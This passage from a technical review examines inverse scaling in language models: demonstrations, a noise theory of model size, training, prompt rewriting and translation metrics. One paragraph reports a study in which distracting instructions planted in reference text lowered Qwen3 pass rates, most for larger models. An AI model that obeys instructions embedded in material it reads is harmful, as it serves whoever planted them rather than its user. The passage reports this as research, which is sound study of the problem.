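| Into the Unknown | 50.4 → 49.3 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 36.0 → 24.3 | 36.7 → 47.9 |
| Redefine | 71.5 → 64.8 | 64.7 → 68.2 | 56.7 → 67.1 | 44.1 → 69.1 |
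| Sig Figs | 40.8 → 41.2 | 37.8 → 37.7 | 26.8 → 34.5 | 59.9 → 74.2 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 57.7 → 12.6 | 76.0 → 50.5 |

The largest model gained the most on every task except Modus Tollens. Without that task, whose scores are hard to interpret, the average gain is zero for the 1B model, 3.4 points for the 8B, 5.4 for the 62B and 17.5 for the 540B. Some of this is because the largest model often started lower than the smallest and had more room to improve. But on Sig Figs it started highest and still gained the most. A possible explanation, based on the distractor account, is that examples can move a model from the wrong task to the right one only if the model can do the right one. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which misread the questions about generics until it saw examples, may be a similar case.

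With one demonstration, scaling became U-shaped or flat on the four tasks where it had still been inverse. But this result depends on the choice of demonstration. When Wei and colleagues used the same example for every question, Pattern Match Suppression returned to inverse scaling, and the largest model scored 0.2% instead of 24.4%.

Adding written-out reasoning to the fixed example usually helped more. The largest model's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 89.0% on NeQA, and all four models scored above 99% on Modus Tollens. But on Sig Figs, the reasoning lowered the largest model's accuracy from 72.8% to 32.5%.

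McKenzie and colleagues tried many more demonstrations, up to 72 or as many as would fit, on Anthropic's models and on DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They report that the trend with size improved on most tasks and name four, including Pattern Match Suppression and Modus Tollens. In other cases, such as Memo Trap on Anthropic's models, demonstrations raised the score at every size, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones (inverse scaling).

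Demonstrations hurt Anthropic's larger models on NeQA and every model tested on Sig Figs except PaLM 540B, which was already above chance on Sig Figs and benefited from an example. The Sig Figs examples may have hurt because they made it clearer that the task was rounding but not which kind. On Resisting Correction, where the model has to copy text without fixing its errors, scores rose as demonstrations were added, then fell at the two highest numbers of demonstrations.

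The results of a small study from the same period are consistent with the PaLM results. San Joaquin and Haroen (2022), in *Understanding How Model Size Affects Few-shot Instruction Prompting*, asked models to pick the sentence in which a marked adjective had been replaced by its opposite. Without examples, accuracy hardly varied with size. Among four of Meta's OPT models, the largest was the most accurate only when the prompt contained ten examples. Among four InstructGPT models, the largest was the least accurate with one example and with two. San Joaquin and Haroen suggest that larger models have memorised more ordinary sentences and need more examples to disregard them, but they didn't test this. With 300 questions, each score has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the models' ranking at any given number of examples is uncertain.

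### A theory of noise and model size

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason why larger models might be more sensitive to noise. They study a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a list of numbers, or features, and its label is a weighted sum of them. The weights differ from task to task, so the model has to infer them from the demonstrations.

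The model has one layer with a single attention head, without the usual non-linear step. It estimates how each feature relates to the label in the demonstrations, then applies that estimate to the new input. Shi and colleagues measure the model's size by the rank *r* of a matrix in this layer, which is the number of independent directions in the input that the matrix can use. In the simplest case, each direction is one feature.

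Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the features along these directions, from largest to smallest, and let *T* be their sum. If each training prompt contains *N* demonstrations, the best possible model of rank *r* gives direction *i* the weight

*v*ᵢ = *N* / ((*N* + 1)λᵢ + *T*) for *i* ≤ *r*, and 0 for *i* > *r*

The small model therefore keeps the *r* strongest directions of the large model, with the same weights, and drops the others.

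Now take two directions, with variances λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1. The strong one might stand for words like "positive" and "negative", and the weak one for words like "even" and "just". Suppose that the label depends only on the strong direction. A rank-1 model then uses everything it needs, and a rank-2 model also uses a direction that doesn't matter. The rank-2 model's mean squared error is higher by

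(1/*M*) × (*S* + σ²) × (*N*λ₂ / ((*N* + 1)λ₂ + *T*))²

where *M* is the number of demonstrations in the test prompt, *S* is the variance of the correct labels and σ² is the variance of any noise added to the labels in the demonstrations. With *N* = 94 and *T* = 5, the last factor is (94/100)², or 0.8836. If the strong feature has a weight of 1 in the rule, *S* is 4. With 16 demonstrations and no label noise, the extra error is

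(1/16) × 4 × 0.8836 = 0.22

and with noise as large as the signal (σ² = 4) it doubles to 0.44.

The larger model does worse even when every label is correct. In a sample of only 16 demonstrations, the weak feature correlates with the label to some degree by chance, and the rank-2 model fits this coincidence as if it were part of the rule. With 160 demonstrations, the extra error would be a tenth as large.

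Extra capacity helps if the weak feature matters. The table applies the general error formula from the same paper to the same numbers as above. In the lower two rows, both features have a weight of 1 in the rule.

| Rule and labels | Error at rank 1 | Error at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only, clean labels | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Strong feature only, noisy labels | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| Both features, clean labels | 1.54 | 0.87 |
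| Both features, noisy labels | 1.78 | 1.33 |

The theory predicts that larger models do worse when the task needs only the strongest features and the demonstrations are few or noisy, not that they do worse in general. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a two-layer model with a non-linear step, where size means the number of attention heads.

These results prove that a larger model can be more sensitive to noise without any flaw in its training, since both models in the example are the best possible for their rank. They can't establish that real models fail for this reason. A real language model has many layers, learns from ordinary text rather than prepared sets of demonstrations, and usually gains depth and training data along with width. The simple model also has no semantic prior, because its training tasks are as likely to give a feature a negative weight as a positive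 one. The rank-1 and rank-2 models would both follow the flipped rule if every label in the prompt were flipped. The theory therefore can't explain why small language models stick to the usual meaning of "positive", although Shi and colleagues present flipped-label tests on Llama models as support for it.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment that inserted an irrelevant sentence into film reviews. In Llama 2 13B, attention between the label and the text fell mostly on the relevant sentence, while in the 70B model it fell on both. The theory predicts this difference, but the experiment used only two models and 100 prompts, and a model can attend to a sentence without that sentence changing its answer.

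Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested a similar idea on older models with up to 13 billion parameters. They put a short text before a factual question and measured how much it raised the model's raw score, or logit, for a wrong answer that appeared in the text. When the text was a random word, such as "Calculator" before a question about Germany's capital, the increase was 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. When it was a false statement, such as one naming Munich as the capital, the increase was 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. Larger models were more affected by random words and much less affected by false claims. The noise theory explains the result for random words but not for false claims, because resisting a false claim takes stored knowledge, which the simple model doesn't have.

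### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models do well on several of the original tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of them. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most scores were nearly perfect on the two tasks with misleading demonstrations, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. But on Memo Trap, Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't. These tests varied how long the models reasoned, not the size of the model, so they show that capable models can do most of these tasks but not how larger and smaller models in the same family compare.

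Gema and colleagues also built new tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. In one, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without examples, models that reasoned longer relied less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress. Examples largely corrected this, as long as they resembled the test cases. In a variant with several groups of students, the typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points with examples from the same group and 1.2 to 1.5 with examples from a different group, and more reasoning did not correct the larger error.

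Demonstrations of a false rule can still mislead current models. For *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 prompts in which several examples follow a pseudoscientific rule and the final question asks for the real answer. They measured the share of real answers, counting only responses that gave either the real answer or the one implied by the false rule. Between the Qwen3 base models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, this share fell from 27.6% to 24.1%, while accuracy on a test of learning from valid examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. Removing the false examples raised the share of real answers by about 30 percentage points on average.

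Li and colleagues describe the fall from 27.6% to 24.1% as inverse scaling, but it is small. The prompts come from 700 theories with five versions each, and if a model tends to treat all five alike, each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. It is safer to conclude that a large increase in size didn't help. The right behaviour is also debatable, because the prompts only hint that the rule is someone's personal theory, and applying it is what few-shot prompting normally requires. Even so, the best of six frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the real answer only 55% of the time by this measure, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 14% of the time. Training appears to matter more than size here. Two established methods of training models to make better use of examples worsened the problem, while a new method that mixed valid and invalid rules improved both abilities.

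Distracting instructions in a prompt provide a clearer case of inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues had expected prompt injection to remain a problem for larger models, and *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports a similar failure in Qwen3. When reference text in the prompt contained distracting instructions and thinking was turned off, the average pass rate was 66.0% for the 0.6B model and 37.6% for the 235B model. Turning thinking on lowered the scores of models up to about 32 billion parameters and partly restored those of the largest.

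*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found the opposite trend in the same family. Distracting material in the prompt generally reduced accuracy less in larger Qwen3 models, although the 14B and 32B models were almost equal. The two results are compatible if larger models are better at recognising irrelevant information but also more likely to follow anything phrased as an instruction.

Smaller models also sometimes beat larger ones on ordinary benchmarks that weren't designed to mislead. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different sizes within four vision-language families, without demonstrations, on categories of questions from standard tests. The smaller model was ahead by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Many of these leads are small enough to be chance, but some are not. On a set of 150 jigsaw puzzles, Qwen3-VL 4B beat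 the 32B model by 22 points, and Molmo 2 4B beat the 8B model by 21. In 87% of the affected cases, accuracy moved both up and down as size increased, which resembles the irregular curves of the Prize tasks more than a general decline with size.

Saxena and colleagues don't establish why these models fail, but one possible reason in text models is that larger ones write too much. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested models on 1,485 problems from five common benchmarks. On 115 of them, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with 70 billion or more. In a follow-up test of seven models on these 115 problems, the small models led by 44.2 points. Asking for brief answers cut the lead to 14.8 points, mostly because the large models improved by 26.3. With brief answers, the large models moved ahead on the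 mathematics and science problems.

Because Hakim chose the problems on which large models had done badly, some of that improvement would probably have appeared with any change of prompt. Chance alone can't easily explain why the small models, chosen for doing well, lost only 3.1 points. A fairer test would also include prompts for brief answers on the problems where large models had been ahead, to measure how much accuracy they lose there.

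## How training and prompt optimisation let a smaller model overtake a larger one

Some reversals happen because the larger model follows a misleading pattern or writes too much. Others happen because the smaller model had an advantage unrelated to size, such as more training text for each parameter, training closer to the task, more computation per answer or a better prompt. Researchers can test whether such an advantage explains a reversal by giving it to the larger model too and comparing again. Few of the studies below do this fully, but in those that do, most or all of the smaller model's lead disappears.

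### More training text for each parameter

The computation needed to train a dense language model is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on less text or a small one on more. Around 2021, most developers of large models chose the first option and used about 300 billion tokens whatever the model's size.

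Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested whether a smaller model trained on more data could outperform a larger one. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With five demonstrations in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla scored higher in 51 subjects, the same in two and lower in four.

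They had predicted this from more than 400 smaller training runs, to which they fitted the formula

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that no model could avoid, the second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little training text. Cutting *N* to a quarter raises the second term, but it lets the same compute process four times as much text, which lowers the third. At Gopher's compute budget, the third term fell by more than the second rose, so the total loss went down. The estimated best size for that budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

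Demonstrations didn't cause this reversal. The table shows accuracy without demonstrations and with 64, with the gain in brackets. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, used 10 demonstrations instead of 64.

| Test | Chinchilla, 70B | Gopher, 280B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 16.6 → 35.5 (+18.9) | 10.1 → 28.2 (+18.1) |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 → 72.3 (+5.3) | 52.8 → 61.3 (+8.5) |
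| TruthfulQA | 43.6 → 66.7 (+23.1) | 29.5 → 43.7 (+14.2) |

Chinchilla was already ahead on all three without demonstrations, and neither model consistently gained more from them.

Nobody trained a 280-billion-parameter model like Gopher at the best ratio, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimate would take 5.9 trillion tokens and about 17 times Gopher's computation. But their formula predicts that the larger of two models trained on the same amount of text will do better, because only the second term differs and it is smaller for the larger model. So Chinchilla's win shows that Gopher's developers had divided their budget badly, not that 280 billion parameters were a handicap. The two models also differed slightly in optimiser, tokenizer and mix of training text. Chinchilla trained on four times as much text, so its training text is more likely to have included some of the test material, a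 concern Hoffmann and colleagues raise about their tests of plain text prediction.

Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 and Gopher had between one and two. Developers now go far beyond 20 for small models because these are cheap to run once trained, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The ratio can also vary a lot within a model family. It is about 4,700 for Alibaba's 1.5B Qwen2 model and about 24,000 for the 0.5B model.

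### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning mostly changes what a model does with a request, whereas training on more text makes it better at predicting text in general. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 more likely to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

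The contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt written to make it follow instructions. In one published example, the models were asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog. The 175-billion-parameter base model produced three more requests for stories, while the InstructGPT model of the same size wrote the story.

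Ouyang and colleagues also gave the largest model the same training. The contractors preferred its outputs to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time and to few-shot GPT-3's 71% of the time. The second figure is presumably lower because the examples in the prompt had already provided some of what tuning provides. Both comparisons are between models of the same size, so they show that tuning helps a large model too, but not how far the tuned 175-billion-parameter model is ahead of the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter one.

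This reversal was in people's preferences, not test scores. Most of the prompts asked for writing or ideas, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. The reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks. Mixing in some of the original text-prediction training removed the drop on HellaSwag, but only reduced it on translation and two reading-comprehension tests.

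On one task, tuning widened the gap between larger and smaller models. *Instruction Induction* (2022) gave models a few input-output pairs and asked for the instruction that connects them. The largest InstructGPT model reached at least 75% of human performance on 13 of 24 tasks and did far better than the original GPT-3. Tuning gave the smaller models no clear advantage, and none of them could really infer the instructions.

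A more recent test covers many small open models. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, gave 41 models short requests to sort by purpose, so that "Set an alarm for 7am" should get the label for setting an alarm. The main score averages results over eight test sets, all without demonstrations. These are the Qwen2.5 models, leaving out the 1.5B size, whose tuned version ran on a different set of questions:

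| Qwen2.5 size | Base | Instruction-tuned | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.205 | 0.274 | 0.069 |
| 3B | 0.538 | 0.632 | 0.094 |
| 7B | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.025 |

The tuned 3B model beat the 7B base model by 0.032. Tuning improved the score by 0.012 to 0.095 in all six pairs that Ganesh and colleagues compared, and they conclude that tuning can outweigh a moderate increase in model size.

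Here the larger model got the same treatment and still scored lower, but only by 0.007. With this many test questions, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the two tuned models are effectively level. That is still a poor result for a model with more than twice the parameters, and the test doesn't show why it happened. Sorting short requests may not need 7 billion parameters.

Even the tuned 3B model's clearer lead, over the 7B base model, doesn't hold on every test set. On two of the larger sets, both made up of requests to digital assistants, the base model scored higher (0.694 to 0.650 and 0.600 to 0.588). The tuned model's advantage comes almost entirely from three sets of messages to online shops and a gaming site, where the published averages imply that it scored about 0.60 and the base model 0.52. The prompts asked for only the label, and any other output counted as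 wrong. Ganesh and colleagues don't report how often that happened, so tuning may have improved the format of the answers more than the model's ability to classify messages.

A ninth test, on airline queries, included five demonstrations in the prompt, and the advantage of tuning mostly disappeared. The base version scored higher in all five pairs of models with at least 3 billion parameters. The 7B base model got 79.8% right, and its tuned version got 46.2%. This is only one test, and about three-quarters of its questions share a single label. Still, the result fits the InstructGPT comparison, where demonstrations gave a base model some of the benefit of tuning.

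### Reinforcement learning on the task itself

Training can also target the test more directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. *Beyond Forgetting* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B this way on ten kinds of algorithmic puzzle, such as breaking a simple cipher or measuring out water with jugs, and a second copy on six kinds of algebra problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

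| Problems | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic puzzles | 17.5 | 63.3 | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| Algebra | 43.2 | 90.4 | 66.6 | 94.8 |

The 4B model was trained on problems from the same generators that produced the test, while the 32B model and GPT-5.5 were not. The result is useful to someone choosing between training a small model and running a larger one as it is. It can't show the effect of size, because Luo and colleagues didn't train the 32B model and leave larger models to future work. Their method mixes earlier kinds of problem back in while the model learns new ones, but the 4B model also scored well above the 32B model without it, reaching 49.9% and 88.2% when trained on one kind of problem after another.

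Every model also had to finish within 1,024 tokens, including its reasoning. Luo and colleagues print the 4B model's attempts at one of the jug puzzles. Before training, it found the shortest, ten-step solution but kept rechecking it and reached the limit before answering. Right after training on jug puzzles, it gave that solution as its answer. By the end of the whole course, its reasoning was less than half as long as it had been right after the jug-puzzle training. So part of the gain came from learning to stop in time, and the 32B model, with no such practice, may have lost marks for the same reason. A run with a much higher limit would show how many marks it lost this way.

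The limit probably distorts another comparison in the study more severely. On four-option picture puzzles about three-dimensional shapes, GPT-5.5 scored 0.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so almost none of its responses can have contained a valid answer. The trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 32.5%, and the untrained 32B model of the same family scored 27.7%. Both scores are close to guessing, and with about 200 test puzzles, the difference between them could easily be chance.

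### Distillation and extra computation per answer

In distillation, which Meta used in training Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a stronger one (the teacher). This adds no parameters, but it gives the student a better training signal than ordinary text does. The student may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, or only the text the teacher writes. Because the student learns by imitation, it seems more likely to overtake a model from the same family trained without distillation than to overtake the teacher.

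Test conditions can also erase a distilled model's advantage. Ganesh and colleagues included three small models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.598, below Meta's own base (0.632) and tuned (0.644) versions. The one built on a 1.5B Qwen model scored 0.002. The test allowed 20 tokens per answer, and the Qwen model used them all on the start of its reasoning. Yet with five demonstrations, it got 85.8% of the airline queries right, compared with 74.6% for always giving the most common label. The demonstrations probably led it to skip the reasoning and answer at once. A few-shot gain like this reflects the token limit more than anything the model learned from the examples.

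Laboratories' own reports also include cases where a smaller model outscores a larger one, though they rarely isolate the cause. In Google DeepMind's figures for Gemma 4, the dense 12B model scores slightly higher on Tau2 than a mixture-of-experts model with more total parameters. But the mixture-of-experts model uses fewer parameters for each token, so the 12B model used more computation per token.

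A small model can also make up ground by writing several answers. Luo and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each algorithmic puzzle 16 times. They estimated how often at least one answer would be right for different numbers of attempts:

| Qwen3-4B | 1 answer | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.4 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 29.4 |
| After training | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 64.8 |

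With 16 attempts and a perfect way of picking the right one, the untrained 4B model does as well as Qwen3-32B did with a single attempt on a similar set of puzzles (29.3%). But computation per token grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, so 16 answers from a 4B model take about twice as much computation as one answer of the same length from a 32B model. The 32B model could also have been given 16 attempts.

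More attempts help only if the model sometimes gets the problem right. On puzzles about matching the letter patterns of two words, allowing 16 attempts raised the untrained model's score from 59.4% to 98.4%, almost as good as the trained model's. On the jug puzzles, the untrained model solved none even with 16 attempts at each, while the trained model solved 51.5% on the first attempt. Judging by the printed example, some of those failures were probably correct solutions that the model never submitted.

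### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt optimisation doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only bring out abilities the model already has. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BPO, a system that rewrites a user's request before the model answers it. For each of about 14,000 prompts, ChatGPT compared a better and a worse response, then rewrote the prompt to ask for whatever had made the better one better. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then learned from these examples to rewrite prompts. It often adds a request for an explanation, details the user left out or hints about what a good answer should cover.

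GPT-4 judged pairs of responses on four sets of prompts. Each margin below is the share of wins minus the share of losses, averaged over the four sets.

| Llama 2 Chat with BPO | Against the same model without BPO | Against the 70B model without BPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | +17.4 | −7.1 |
| 13B | +18.1 | +11.9 |
| 70B | +16.8 | +16.8 |

The 13B model with rewritten prompts outscored the 70B model with the original prompts. The lead is real but smaller than the average across prompt sets, because the smallest set, with 80 prompts, had the largest margin. On the largest set, with 252 prompts, the 13B model won 48.4% of comparisons and lost 46.8%. If each of the 732 prompts counts equally, the margin is 9.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.6.

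Cheng and colleagues also gave the 70B model prompts rewritten by BPO, and it gained about as much as the smaller models did. With BPO, the 70B model beat the plain 70B model by 16.8 points, while the 13B model beat it by 11.9. They didn't compare the two BPO versions directly, but the 70B model would probably have won. On this evidence, the 13B model overtook the 70B model because only the 13B model had its prompts rewritten, not because rewriting helps small models more.

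Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRIME* that small models gain more from better prompts. They tested seven open models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, on the N-queens problem, which involves placing *N* queens on an *N*-by-*N* chessboard so that none attacks another. Each model saw a board with all but one queen in place and had to name the column for the last. They compared a prompt that only asked for the answer with one that also stated the rules, set out a checking procedure, fixed the output format and included worked examples. The worked examples make this partly a test of few-shot prompting.

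Average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 90.0%, and the link between size and accuracy weakened. Xu and colleagues estimated that each doubling of model size added 7.8 percentage points with the plain prompt and 3.1 with the detailed one. A line fitted to their published averages gives 8.8 and 3.2. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of size fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

Much of this weakening comes from the limit at 100%. Comparing the smallest and largest models on three measures of gain makes this visible:

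| Measure of gain | Qwen3-8B, 24.3% to 83.8% | GPT-OSS-120B, 57.8% to 96.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added | 59.5 | 38.6 |
| Share of errors removed | 79% | 91% |
| Log-odds added | 2.78 | 2.97 |

The small model gained more only in percentage points. Across all seven models, doubling model size raised accuracy by 0.38 in log-odds with the plain prompt and 0.43 with the detailed one, so the link with size did not weaken on that scale. The result is therefore weak evidence that small models make better use of a good prompt. It still matters to someone who needs a given accuracy at low cost, since an 8B model at 83.8% may be good enough.

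The task is also easier than it sounds. No two queens can share a column, so the last queen always goes in the only empty one, and a model needs only to find the missing column number. A prompt that states the column rule comes close to describing this method, which may be why the gains are so large.

All seven models got both the plain and the detailed prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B scored highest with each. Larger models also beat smaller ones within each family, but across families, Gemma3-12B beat Qwen3-14B with both prompts and GPT-OSS-20B beat Gemma3-27B. A smaller model beat GPT-OSS-120B only when their prompts differed. Qwen3-8B scored 83.8% with the detailed prompt, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 57.8% with the plain one.

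### Whose best prompt?

Giving both models the same prompt isn't always the same treatment, because the prompt may suit one of them better. Write *p*ₛ for the small model's best prompt, *p*ₗ for the large model's, and *S*(*p*) for a model's score with prompt *p*. Then

*S*_small(*p*ₗ) − *S*_large(*p*ₗ) ≤ *S*_small(*p*ₛ) − *S*_large(*p*ₗ) ≤ *S*_small(*p*ₛ) − *S*_large(*p*ₛ)

The middle expression compares the models when each uses its own best prompt. Relative to that comparison, testing both on the large model's best prompt can only make the small model look worse, and testing both on the small model's best prompt can only make it look better. A team that spends a month adjusting a prompt for its small model and then tries a large one on the same prompt is measuring the expression on the right.

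The best prompt seems to change with model size. Fodeh and colleagues tested Llama models on assigning codes to messages between patients and clinicians, without giving examples in the prompt. The 1B model did far better than the 8B model with a plain instruction, but far worse with a detailed one. In Hakim's test, asking for brief answers helped large models a lot and hurt small ones a little, though only on problems where large models had done badly.

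BPO is some evidence on the other side. One rewriter, itself a 7B model, helped every model that Cheng and colleagues tried, including much stronger ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rewritten prompts beat the originals by 22.0 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but 10.1 for GPT-4, and by 12.9 for Claude Instant 1.2 but 8.8 for Claude 2, so the weaker model in each pair gained more. A clearer request may help almost any model without being the best prompt for any of them. But when GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the prompts without having learned from the paired responses, answers to the rewritten prompts lost to answers to the originals by 55.6% to 36.9% on the largest test set.

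## Text generation: task fit, output form and scoring

Most of the tests so far had one right answer to each question, such as a label or a number, but a translation, summary or program can be right in many forms. Its score depends partly on which form the model produces and how the scoring method treats that form. Either can change which of two models from the same family scores higher.

### GPT-3's translations

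Brown and colleagues had all eight GPT-3 models translate French, German and Romanian to and from English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the Romanian-to-English scores and the averages over all six directions, with 0, 1 and 64 demonstrations.

| Model | Romanian to English, 0 | 1 | 64 | Six directions, 0 | 1 | 64 |
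|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.08 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 350M | 2.71 | 15.4 | 20.7 | 2.5 | 11.0 | 16.9 |
| 760M | 3.09 | 23.0 | 25.8 | 2.9 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| 1.3B | 3.15 | 26.3 | 29.2 | 2.8 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| 2.7B | 16.3 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| 6.7B | 8.34 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 10.4 | 25.6 | 28.5 |
| 13B | 20.2 | 35.6 | 37.0 | 15.5 | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| 175B | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 33.8 |

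Without demonstrations, the 2.7B model beat the 6.7B model in five of the six directions, and from Romanian to English it scored almost twice as high. The exception was English to Romanian, where both scored below 5. The 2.7B model also beat the 13B model at translating into French and German. With one demonstration, the 6.7B model led the 2.7B model in all six directions. With 64, scores rose with each increase in model size in every direction. Brown and colleagues report a smooth improvement with size in all three settings, which is true of the 64-shot scores but not of the zero-shot ones.

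The 1.3B model's BLEU score rose from 3.15 to 26.3 with a single demonstration. One sentence pair can't teach a model Romanian, so the model must already have been able to translate but didn't do so with the zero-shot prompt. However, adding the demonstration also changed the layout. The zero-shot prompt used the question "What is the English translation of" followed by a sentence, and ended with "A:". The other prompts had no question, only a sentence, an equals sign and its translation. The demonstration may have helped by showing that the output should be a single translated sentence, or the new layout may have been easier to continue. A run with the question layout and one demonstration would have separated these two explanations. The low BLEU score can't identify what went wrong either, because a model scores low whether it copies the source, answers in the wrong language or keeps writing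 after the translation.

The change of layout distorts the few-shot gain on translation, as it does on LAMBADA. Going from no demonstrations to 64 raised the average across the six translation directions by about 20 points for the 1.3B model, the largest gain of any GPT-3 model, and by about 12 for the 175B model. With the layout fixed, going from one demonstration to 64 added between 2.9 and 4.1 points for each of the six largest models, with no clear trend with size. Pokharel and colleagues' multilingual study found no consistent trend in translation either.

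### How BLEU and ROUGE score a text

BLEU compares an output with a reference, usually a translation written by a person. It counts runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words. Let *p*₁ be the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, *p*₂ the share of its two-word runs, and so on, counting a repeated run only as often as the reference contains it. Then

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

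*B* is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the output.

ROUGE is a family of measures used mostly for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in the output and the reference text, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, dividing by the length of the output gives precision, and F1 combines the two.

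Suppose the reference is "the shop is closed on Monday". Here are three invented outputs, scored without punctuation:

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the shop is closed on Sunday | 76.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| sure here is the translation the shop is closed on Monday | 46.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| the shop does not open on Monday | 0.0 | 66.7 | 61.5 |

The first output gets the highest BLEU and F1 even though it has the wrong day. The second contains a perfect translation, but its five opening words lower the share of matches at every length: 6 of its 11 words match the reference, as do 5 of its 10 two-word runs, 4 of its 9 three-word runs and 3 of its 8 four-word runs. The product of these four fractions is 1/22, and its fourth root gives a BLEU of 0.462. The third output is also correct, but its BLEU is zero because it shares no three-word run with the reference.

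In practice BLEU adds up n-gram counts over a whole test set, so one unusual sentence has little effect on the score, but the score drops if a model opens every answer with "Sure, here is the translation". A demonstration without that opening can stop the model from adding it, which raises BLEU without improving the translation. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) guards against this with prompts designed to produce only a translation.

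A model's BLEU score also depends on the program used to compute it. Brown and colleagues scored the same outputs with two versions of BLEU that split text into words differently. For English to French with 64 demonstrations, the 175B model got 32.6 with the first version and 39.9 with the second. That 7.3-point difference is more than twice the 3.1-point gap between the 13B and 175B models on the first version.

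BLEU can also exaggerate a difference between models. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026) asked models to translate each sentence into four Germanic languages and return the results in a structured format. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.93 on BLEU, while Qwen2.5 14B, which is from a different model family, scored 25.73. Their scores were much closer on COMET, a model trained to predict human ratings of translations, at 0.79 and 0.85. Llama returned only 34% of the translations. If the missing ones counted as empty text, BLEU's penalty for short outputs would by itself cut Llama's score by about 85%.

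Generated code can have a higher BLEU score but compile less often. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind et al. (2025) had Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write code for driving scenarios. None of its programs compiled when the prompt had no examples. Adding examples raised the share that compiled to 63%, with a BLEU score of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more elaborate prompt with examples raised BLEU to 0.44, but only 40% of the programs compiled.

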